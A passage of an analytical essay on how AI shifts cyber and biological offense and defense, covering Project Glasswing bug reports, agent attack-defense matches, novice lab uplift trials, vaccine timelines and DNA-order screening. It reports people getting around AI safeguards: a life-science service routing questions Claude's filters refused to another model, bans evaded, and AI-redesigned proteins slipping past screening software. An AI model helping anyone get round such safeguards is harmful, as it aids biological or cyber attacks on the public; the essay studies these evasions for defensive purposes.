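| Patched | 629 |

The models flagged possible flaws six times faster than people could review them, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its reporting. To get around this limit, the company sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the usual independent check.

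That moves the work to people who may have even less time. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, which a vast number of other programs use to transfer data. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. On the dashboard, reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked. The results may differ because the security firms concentrate on the findings that look most serious, and they count a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. Curl is also only one project, and an unusually well-examined one.

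Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or about 12%. This is the closest real figure to *f* in the ten-flaw example, and it is far below the one half at which better searching could start to favor defense. The 12% probably underestimates where *f* will end up, because many of the reports were recent and patches take time. In May, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6%. The 12% is too high in one respect, because it counts released patches whether or not users have installed them.

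Outside critics read the numbers more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the detailed public ledger that accompanies the dashboard. That was 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings over the same two months. In an earlier comment, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier also found it odd that maintainers had patched almost nothing, and objected that Anthropic released too little detail for others to check.

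More encouragingly, the number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, nearly a quarter of all entries. Garrity counts this against the project and says that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else finds and fixes the flaw first. But it hardly matters to the software's users who fixes it. If different searchers do keep finding the same flaws, Rescorla's argument is also weaker than it was, because a flaw that a defender fixes is more likely to be one that an attacker had found or soon would have. However, some of the duplicates could be repeats within Anthropic's own list, which would not be evidence of overlap between rivals.

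Repairs can go much faster when the finder owns the code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) puts the number fixed in the company's own systems at almost 30 times its count of patched open-source flaws. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because an "issue" may be as small as a wrong setting. Anthropic also did not have to persuade volunteers to make the fixes. The Next Web similarly reports that Google's own staff found most of the flaws that the company fixed in a recent Chrome update. A large software maker can have high values of both *p* and *f*, but a small open-source project may soon have only a high *p*.

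### Fixes that break things

A shortage of maintainers is only one reason that fixing flaws lags behind finding them. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time in 23 matches on a hacking practice site. In each match, two teams received identical computers with flaws and had 15 minutes to break into the other team's machine while protecting their own. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

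The result depended on what counted as a successful defense. The defending agents fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of the 46 team entries, while the attacking agents gained access in 28.3%, a statistically significant lead for defense. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when the researchers also required the team's machine to stay fully available, and to 15.2% when they further required that no attacker gain access. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

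The study can help rebut the assumption that AI must favor attackers, but it does not show that the two sides are equal. A test of this kind with 46 entries can easily miss a moderate difference. The defenders also began with full control of their machines, while the attackers had only an address. Comparing the first two defensive figures may be more informative. Of the 25 entries in which an agent fixed something, only 11 kept the machine fully available throughout. Newer models would presumably do better.

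Defenders cannot ignore such mistakes the way the PaperCut attacker did. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that most defensive tasks are not difficult on their own, but defenders have to do huge numbers of them reliably, while attackers depend more on originality. Lohn thinks AI developers get more credit for new abilities than for reliability, which helps attackers more than defenders. Defenders stand to gain a lot if AI can design or test patches reliably.

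Lohn nevertheless declines to say which side AI will favor overall. For *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, the longer study behind this brief, Lohn collected nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 more claims about what makes conflict between computer networks distinctive. Lohn then asked how each would change as AI improved, from today's systems to ones that overcome limits that now seem fixed, and identified 44 expected effects, which do not all favor the same side.

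Even a single change can help both sides. If AI made every kind of computer security work much cheaper, defenders would save more money than attackers because they spend more, but attackers could use their savings to attack more often. The extra attacks might steal more data but cause fewer long outages of important systems. Lohn calls the individual assessments preliminary, and the list of 44 effects doesn't estimate their sizes, so it can't show which will matter most.

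### When attackers adapt

The ten flaws stay the same while both sides look for them, but a real attacker watches what the defender does and responds. If a company installs software that recognizes one kind of intrusion, attackers work on kinds it will not recognize. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this behavior mathematically. In the model, an attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's existing AI less effective, a loss the title calls the "discount".

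In slightly simplified notation, the chance that an attack on one system succeeds is

*qh* / (*qh* + (1 − *q*)(1 + *E*)),

where *q* is the chance of success before either side uses AI, *h* is how much AI strengthens the attack (1 means not at all), and *E* is the effective strength of the defender's AI. Take invented values, with *q* at 20%. A defender who adds AI with *E* = 3 cuts the attacker's chance to about 6%. If the attacker's AI then doubles the strength of the attack (*h* = 2), the chance goes back up to 11%. If it also halves the defender's effectiveness, so that *E* = 1.5, the chance is 17%, nearly what it was at the start. Both sides have spent a lot of money to get there.

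Defenders could try to escape the discount by attacking their own systems first, which is roughly what Project Glasswing does. Bono expects this to shrink the discount but not remove it, because attackers can adapt at once, while defenders have to turn each discovery into a change that doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about the long run because the defender in their model can eventually find and fix every flaw, whereas in Bono's model there is always another way to adapt.

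The most important factor in the model is whether defenders share what they learn. Bono considers a large organisation with many systems and compares the case where signs of an attack on one system help protect the others with the case where they don't. If the earlier defender with *E* = 3 has ten systems and every warning helps all ten, each system keeps the full protection and the attacker's chance against each stays at 6%. If warnings help only the system attacked and the same effort is split evenly across the ten, *E* falls to 0.3 for each system and the attacker's chance against each rises to 16%. Without sharing, the protection of each system approaches zero as the number of systems grows.

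Bono extends the argument from one organisation to many, though without a formal proof. When a bank buys better private defenses, part of the effect is to send the attacker to a different bank, so banks together may buy too much private defense. They also report too little of what they have seen, because most of the benefit of a report goes to others. The model contains no data, and some of its results depend on how quickly the attacker's AI wears down the defense, which nobody has measured. It is also less useful when attackers break into a supplier and reach the customers through a trusted update, since shared warnings can then help only after the intruder is inside. But the incentive problem is familiar from pollution and vaccination, and it does not depend on the exact formula.

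### Giving defenders the better models first

AI companies have tried to help defenders by giving selected ones early access to their strongest models. OpenAI has a program called Daybreak, but Anthropic's Project Glasswing is better documented. It started with about 50 partners, according to Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. Help Net Security names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. By the summer Anthropic had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In October it merged the project with another access program into three tiers, according to Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Anthropic released an improved model in November, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

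Suppose the defenders in the ten-flaw example have a head start, finding each flaw with probability 0.9 while attackers, with weaker models, find each with probability 0.1. If the defenders fix everything they find, the attackers have about a 10% chance of holding a usable flaw, compared with 61% when both sides search at 0.1. If the defenders fix only 60% of what they find, the chance is 38%. Once the attackers catch up and also search at 0.9, it rises to 61% if the defenders fix everything they find and 99% if they fix 60%. The head start therefore helps defenders most if they finish their repairs before it ends.

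Defenders' head start may also be shorter than it looks. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and Garrity says that AI's usefulness for this work goes well beyond any single company's model. If they are right, some attackers already have tools nearly as good as Mythos.

It makes sense for Glasswing to partner with the makers of widely used software, because one fix at Microsoft or in the Linux kernel can protect millions of machines outside the project. Open-source maintainers who aren't partners can also request a scan of their code, using a tool Anthropic launched in October, but they have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms themselves.

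The people left out are mostly those who were already badly protected. Murphy and Stone's "trailing-edge" firms, which have old software and few security staff, would gain little from access to a model like Mythos because they could not act on most of what it found. They depend on others to find flaws, fix them and send updates. For common products, that may happen faster than before. But a town council may take its bookings through a program that a local contractor wrote in 2009 and no longer supports. An attacker's agent can search that program as easily as any other, and a friendly researcher who finds the flaw first has nobody to report it to.

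## Biological attack and the trials of beginners with AI help

A biological weapon uses a virus, a bacterium or a toxin from a living thing to cause illness or death. Language models can explain how to make one, plan the work and suggest what went wrong, but the user still has to do the work by hand, with physical materials in a laboratory. How much the models help an attacker therefore depends on why untrained people fail. AI could make an attack much easier if beginners are information-limited, meaning they fail mostly because they don't know what to do, but it should help less if they fail because laboratory work takes practice.

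Two trials published in February 2026 compared beginners who had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with beginners who had only the internet. AI helped a great deal in the computer-based trial, but in the laboratory trial it made no clear difference to how many people finished.

### The computer trial

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of hard biology problems. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve either medicine or weapons, and "in silico" means on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They used AI for one task and only the internet for the next, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills worked on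 longer problems, usually one each, with or without AI. The longest problems allowed up to 13 hours.

The odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, were 4.16 times as high for beginners with AI as for those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is a large gain, but the beginners with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

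Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On one virology test, the beginners with AI scored 28%, the experts 22% and the beginners without AI 5%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so extra time may explain part of the beginners' lead. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49% alone, while beginners using them scored 25%. Beginners who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

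AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this made the problem a test of reading rather than of finding knowledge. If so, much of AI's advantage on the other problems may have come from finding the right knowledge. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this result is weak evidence.

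Anthropic found a similar gain in planning. In trials described in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with Claude 4 models without safeguards got much higher marks from specialists, and had far fewer critical mistakes, than plans written with only the internet. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, found no significant difference. Such results can go out of date within two years, and they don't show whether anyone could carry out the plans.

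### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit research group, tested the practical side. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

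The laboratory had all the necessary equipment. Participants received safety training and, before they were assigned to groups, four hours of training in how to use AI. They had no other instruction, so they had to work out how to do each task and which supplies to request. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic code. Participants used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The AI companies' usual safety filters were off.

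Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about three times in four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
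|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: handling small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Extension: measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but only the difference in growing cells came close to statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, on average. Hong and colleagues then divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in assembling DNA.

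A score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps build on one another. Someone who never starts a task also misses every later step, so one early lead can be counted many times. Hong and colleagues therefore also compared how far each person got. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. AI probably helped, mostly by getting more people started and further along.

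### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

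Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

The trial is better evidence against a very large benefit. Its interval excludes a gain as big as the one in the computer trial, which was roughly three and a half times. This comparison is rough because the tasks were so different, but many specialists had expected a gain large enough for the trial to detect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong records in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it.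 The forecasters overestimated both how well beginners would do on their own and how much AI would help them.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Small gains like this could matter in a long process. If three stages each independently became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole process would become about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. But the estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.3, probably in part because AI did not raise the success rate in assembling DNA.

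Even the nine who finished were a long way from making a weapon. They did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials from suppliers, some of whom screen orders for dangerous DNA, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get better at using AI. In an account published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, a researcher who helped run the trial thinks it may have underestimated what the models could do. For example, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who uploaded more pictures, or used AI more, did not do significantly better at growing cells.

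### The part that wrong advice played

The laboratory result could mean that beginners mainly lacked hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which would fit if people learn laboratory technique best by watching it. The AI group also lost some confidence in AI between the second week and the last, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

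In November 2026 a second team found that many participants had gone wrong before the work required manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports this reanalysis by SecureBio, a group that works to prevent biological threats, and RAND, an American research institute. The team read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, the only one in which that group had done worse. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so AI should have been good at it.

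Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but the count from the notebooks was different. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
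| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

These beginners failed partly because they lacked good information. In the new count, 31 people took an unworkable plan into the laboratory, and only 17 failed with a workable one. The models had often given incorrect advice in their conversations with the beginners. The original count had seemed to show that practical skill was the main obstacle, because 44 people had the right materials and still failed.

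Twelve successes among 29 people is a rate of 41%, but that is an upper estimate of how well the whole group would have done with a workable plan, because the 29 who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. If the other 48 had received the same plan and succeeded half as often, the rate for the whole group would have been about 28%. If none of them had succeeded, it would have been 16%. The reanalysis also used each person's last attempt, so anyone who began with the right plan, failed at the practical work and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure. That would make the practical work look easier than it was.

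Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND find that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect a new trial could show more uplift. That seems likely for this task, since so many people never got past its planning stage. It is less clear how much better beginners would do on all three core tasks, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed this task.

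Tests of AI models without human users can't show whether a beginner could follow a model's advice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. A model that does well on these tasks should give better advice, but the test doesn't include beginners trying to follow it.

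METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and AI companies released four leading models while it was under way. Finding people who can organise such trials is harder than finding the money. The next trial should be easier to interpret, because researchers now know roughly how well beginners do without AI.

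### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many specialists doubt that better advice would be enough. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a historian of weapons programs at George Mason University, argues this in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown University journal. She writes that since the 1980s, each advance in biotechnology has prompted warnings that it would "de-skill" the making of biological weapons, allowing people with little training to do it. In her view, the people giving these warnings overrate written instructions, which leave out much of what their writers know.

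Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed it sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Something similar happened with the Soviet smallpox weapon.

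Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some tacit knowledge exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Secret programs have particular trouble building this knowledge, because the precautions that hide them also stop their members from learning from one another. She adds that turning a dangerous organism into a weapon takes further stages, each requiring different skills, and that a failure at any of them can ruin the whole project.

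The Soviet cases are strong evidence that trained people with good instructions can still fail. They are weaker evidence about a small group today, because they concern production for a state's arsenal. The factory's staff also had no AI to answer questions when something went wrong. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that beginners can't tell when an AI's advice is wrong. The reanalysis supports her, since 31 people in the AI group took unworkable plans into the laboratory. But as models give less bad advice, this obstacle may shrink even if beginners get no better at spotting it.

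Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, answered this school of thought in October 2026 in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks or months. They estimate that learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to harm require only basic skills.

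They cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects that American institutions awarded in 2022 as evidence that those skills are common. But most of those graduates had teachers, and an attacker might not. Active Site's participants had none, so their results are a better test of what such an attacker could do. More than half of those without AI managed to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Anthropic saw a similar result in a small laboratory trial in 2024, where all eight participants did surprisingly well on basic procedures, with or without AI. But only about 6% of Active Site's participants completed all three core tasks in 156 hours, even with a fully equipped laboratory.

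In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) also argue that trusting tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. His case shows that one determined person can acquire difficult practical skills alone. But it is weak evidence of how often such people succeed, because those who fail attract less attention, and it involves chemistry rather than biology.

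Both sides think that expert judgment takes years to acquire and that current models can help people who already have some skill. They disagree about whether an attacker needs expert judgment at all. The answer depends on details of particular weapons that researchers have good reason not to publish, so outsiders can't easily check either claim. The publications on each side are also less independent of one another than they might seem. Ouagrham-Gormley wrote both the best-known history and the recent critique, and SecureBio's staff contributed to the computer trial, the reanalysis and the October reply.

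The trials don't fully support either side. A lack of basic hand skills seems to be a weaker barrier than many experts assumed, and poor information a stronger one, but completing a long series of steps remains hard. Automated laboratories may eventually reduce the skill that users need, although people still had to build, supply and sometimes repair a recent one (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*).

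### What AI offers trained scientists

A trained scientist already has the practical skills that beginners lack, and often a laboratory and experienced colleagues. AI can still save them time or supply knowledge from a neighboring field. Researchers have less evidence from controlled studies on how AI helps scientists than on how it helps beginners. According to METR, experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define in original research, and dangerous topics require closer supervision.

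According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well short of being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. Its models have since improved, and the company says it can no longer give that assurance about the current ones. It has put stronger restrictions on the most capable models, and these restrictions also block some legitimate research.

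The same report, from September, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In all five, the scientists had got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. The company withheld their names and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request came through a service for life scientists, whose developers later arranged for another company's model to receive the questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research.

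In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that the help was mainly clerical. In the third case, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The filters let this through because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases concerned toxins, in projects that mostly aimed at new medicines, and the filters hardly interfered.

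These cases show that trained scientists want such help enough to evade restrictions to get it. They don't show how much difference the help made, because nobody knows what these scientists would have done without Claude. The cases are also atypical. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions of states it considers hostile, most of the roughly 35 research projects it found were ordinary civilian science.

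Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, warns against treating the cases as evidence of a secret weapons program (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). All the viruses and toxins involved occur naturally and matter to public health, and armed forces also study diseases to protect their own troops. The scientists may have hidden their identities to conceal a weapons program, or because they wanted the best available tools and had no legal way to get them.

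A grant application is also a small part of a research project. If a team spends 20 of a project's 100 weeks reading, planning, writing and analysing, making that part ten times faster saves only 18 weeks. But good advice can also shorten the other 80 weeks, which are laboratory work. If 40 of those weeks went to experiments that failed because of poor choices, and AI helped the team avoid half of those failures, it would save another 20 weeks and the project would take 62. For trained scientists, the largest gain from AI may therefore come from better decisions about which experiments to run, and timing a grant application doesn't measure that gain.

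## Biological defense, vaccines and the screening of DNA orders

Like the scientists in Anthropic's cases, vaccine developers use AI to speed up planning, but other work takes most of the time. Nearly every step in the development of the first COVID-19 vaccines has a public date, so they show how small a share of the time planning can take.

### The first COVID-19 vaccines

A team led by the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the genetic sequence of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finished designing a vaccine. It contains messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for the body's cells to make one of the virus's proteins, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Scientists design such a vaccine mostly by choosing the instructions, which they can do on a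 computer.

| Date | Step for Moderna's vaccine | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Design finished | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | Main trial begins | 198 |
| 16 November | First results from the main trial | 310 |
| 18 December | US authorisation | 342 |
| 19 April 2021 | Every American adult may book a vaccination | 464 |

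The United States authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, which uses the same technique, a week before Moderna's. Britain had already begun giving the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine to the public on 8 December.

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days before authorisation. If an AI had produced the same design instantly, Americans could have had the vaccine on 16 December instead of 18 December.

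The design took only two days because researchers had already spent years working out how to deliver messenger RNA into cells, and had learned from related coronaviruses which protein to copy and how to hold it in a useful shape. For some other diseases, researchers still don't know what to design. Scientists identified HIV in 1983 and have no vaccine four decades later, largely because nobody has found a design that works. Better design tools could save years against a virus like HIV, and an attacker might use either that kind of virus or one that researchers already know how to design a vaccine for.

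### Which steps could be shorter

Moderna needed 25 days to make its first batch of vials and another 17 to test them. Part of that testing is waiting to see whether microbes grow in a sample, which usually takes 14 days regardless of how intelligent the researchers are.

AI could save more time in the 133 days between the first dose and the main trial. Moderna spent much of that time giving different doses to small groups and measuring their immune responses. A model that reliably predicted the best dose would let a company test fewer doses. Halving this stage would have saved about 66 days, 33 times as much as designing the vaccine instantly would have. Good predictions would also help companies avoid failures. In December 2020 Sanofi and GSK announced that their vaccine had produced a weak response in older adults because the doses contained too little of the active ingredient. The mistake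 delayed the vaccine by months.

Moderna's main trial had 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. Each had two injections 28 days apart, and Moderna counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second, so no illness in a volunteer's first six weeks counted. After that, the company had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus in ordinary life. The first results were based on 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group.

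Trial planners can shorten that wait by choosing places where more people are falling ill. Suppose 15,000 people have had the dummy injection and 0.3% of them fall ill each month. It then takes two months to reach 90 cases, but only one month in towns where 0.6% fall ill each month. AI could help forecast where an epidemic is heading, and a month saved this way is 15 times what designing the vaccine instantly would have saved. Regulators also added a wait, because they wanted at least two months of safety data on half the volunteers after their last injection. They could have asked for less, but many people already distrusted a vaccine developed so quickly.

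The US government had already removed one long delay by paying companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so production ran alongside the trials. Even so, the US vaccinated about 3 million people by the end of 2020, when officials had hoped for 20 million. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI can help plan a factory, predict which ingredient will run short and schedule deliveries. It probably helps less with a shortage of filters, nurses or the special fats that surround the RNA.

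### Cheaper protein design

The design step has continued to get easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. A protein that binds tightly to part of a virus may stop the virus from entering cells, so such a design could be the starting point for a drug or diagnostic test.

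*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026), an article in Chinese, reports that 35 of the 322 small proteins the laboratory tested (10.9%) bound to their targets. GPT-6.2 worked with specialised biology models, which supplied the sequences and helped choose which designs to test. In a second experiment, on the parts of small antibodies that grip a target, 128 of 182 redesigned sequences (70%) bound. That task is easier because it starts from an antibody that already works.

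The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%, though this figure and the 10.9% come from different experiments. If each design succeeds independently, a laboratory needs to test about 20 designs at 10.9% to have a 90% chance of at least one success, and about 11 at 19%. The nine extra tests make little difference to a laboratory that can run hundreds. In practice, successes cluster on the easier targets, so a hard target might need many more tests.

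Turning a protein that binds into a medicine still takes a lot of work. Eli Lilly's first antibody against COVID-19 received US emergency authorisation in November 2020, only 39 days before Moderna's vaccine. By the following April, the regulator had withdrawn permission to use the antibody alone because new variants resisted it. Quick redesign would help against resistant variants, but the new version would still need manufacturing and at least some testing in people. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina is optimistic that AI can speed up the development and mass production of vaccines, but expects physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

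### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. That is less than a third of the time Moderna needed.

Meeting the 100-day target would take more than running the steps of 2020 a little faster. Moderna's two days of design, 25 days of manufacture and 17 days of testing, plus the six weeks before any volunteer's illness could count, add up to 86 days. That leaves two weeks for the early trials, the main trial's results and the regulator's decision. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, the international fund that first proposed the target, therefore wants to do much of the work in advance. It supports prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, so that developers would already know a safe dose and a suitable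 design. Regulators might then allow early use based on blood tests that show an immune response, before a large trial has counted enough cases.

In the mission's first four years, nobody took a vaccine for a new disease from sequence to authorisation on that schedule. The nearest successes were in Rwanda and Uganda. Rwanda began vaccinating health workers nine days after it declared an outbreak of Marburg virus in September 2024, and Uganda started a trial against the Sudan strain of Ebola four days after declaring an outbreak in January 2025. Both countries used experimental vaccines that manufacturers had already made for known viruses. The outbreaks ended with too few cases to show whether the vaccines worked. The two responses are good evidence that stored doses and agreed trial plans save time, but they give little indication of how fast anyone could respond to a virus that nobody had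 prepared for.

### Checking DNA orders

Screening DNA orders can stop a biological attack before a vaccine is needed. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA online from companies that make it to specification. Many of these companies use software to compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and someone examines the matches. They may also check that the customer is a real laboratory. If a company refuses an order, an attacker can't get the DNA from it, even if they know exactly which sequence they need.

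AI can weaken the screening of DNA orders, because design programs can alter a protein's sequence until it no longer resembles the original. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how well screening software detected dangerous proteins redesigned this way. Microsoft, which led the study, reports that thousands of variants went undetected. The team then worked with the software's makers on an update. According to GlobalSpec, a trade publication, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

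Neither number measures how many working weapons would get through, because the variants were computer predictions and some or most of the proteins might not have functioned. The 3% also applies only to the redesign methods used in that study, and newer methods may evade screening more often. The researchers arranged the repair before they made the problem public, as is often done with software flaws. The bibliography on *The Paraphrase Project*, a page about the work, lists a first technical report by Wittmann and Horvitz from October 2023, almost two years before the paper appeared in *Science*.

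The fix was easy to distribute because screening software is information. A vaccine maker has to produce another dose for each person, but the maker of a screening program can send the same update to every supplier that uses it. There are also far fewer DNA suppliers than computers that need patches, and updating screening software does not require a hospital to stop work. By making skilled thinking easier to obtain, AI helps the defender here about as directly as it helps the attacker.

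Screening still costs money. If a supplier receives 10,000 sequences a day and its software wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have 100 false alarms to examine every day. Software that uses broader criteria to catch redesigned proteins may produce more. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) finds that screening is already cheap enough for many companies to do it voluntarily, but companies that don't screen save that money, which puts the responsible ones at a disadvantage.

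Those companies also limit what everyone else's screening achieves. Sentinel Bio, an American nonprofit, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In a simplified example where 80% of suppliers screen and each of those has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught, but one who knows which supplier doesn't screen has no chance of being caught. This is why Sentinel Bio also wants suppliers' policies to leave attackers unsure where an order might succeed. Reporting refused orders to the police matters too, because an attacker whose refused order goes unreported is free to try again.

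Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set out these targets for Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They also write that advances in laboratory technique and in AI agents mean many current screening methods may need further repairs, and that screening might one day become less robust than they had hoped. This admission carries some weight because they have reason to present screening favorably. Their organisation funds this work, and Alexanian also co-wrote the Microsoft study.

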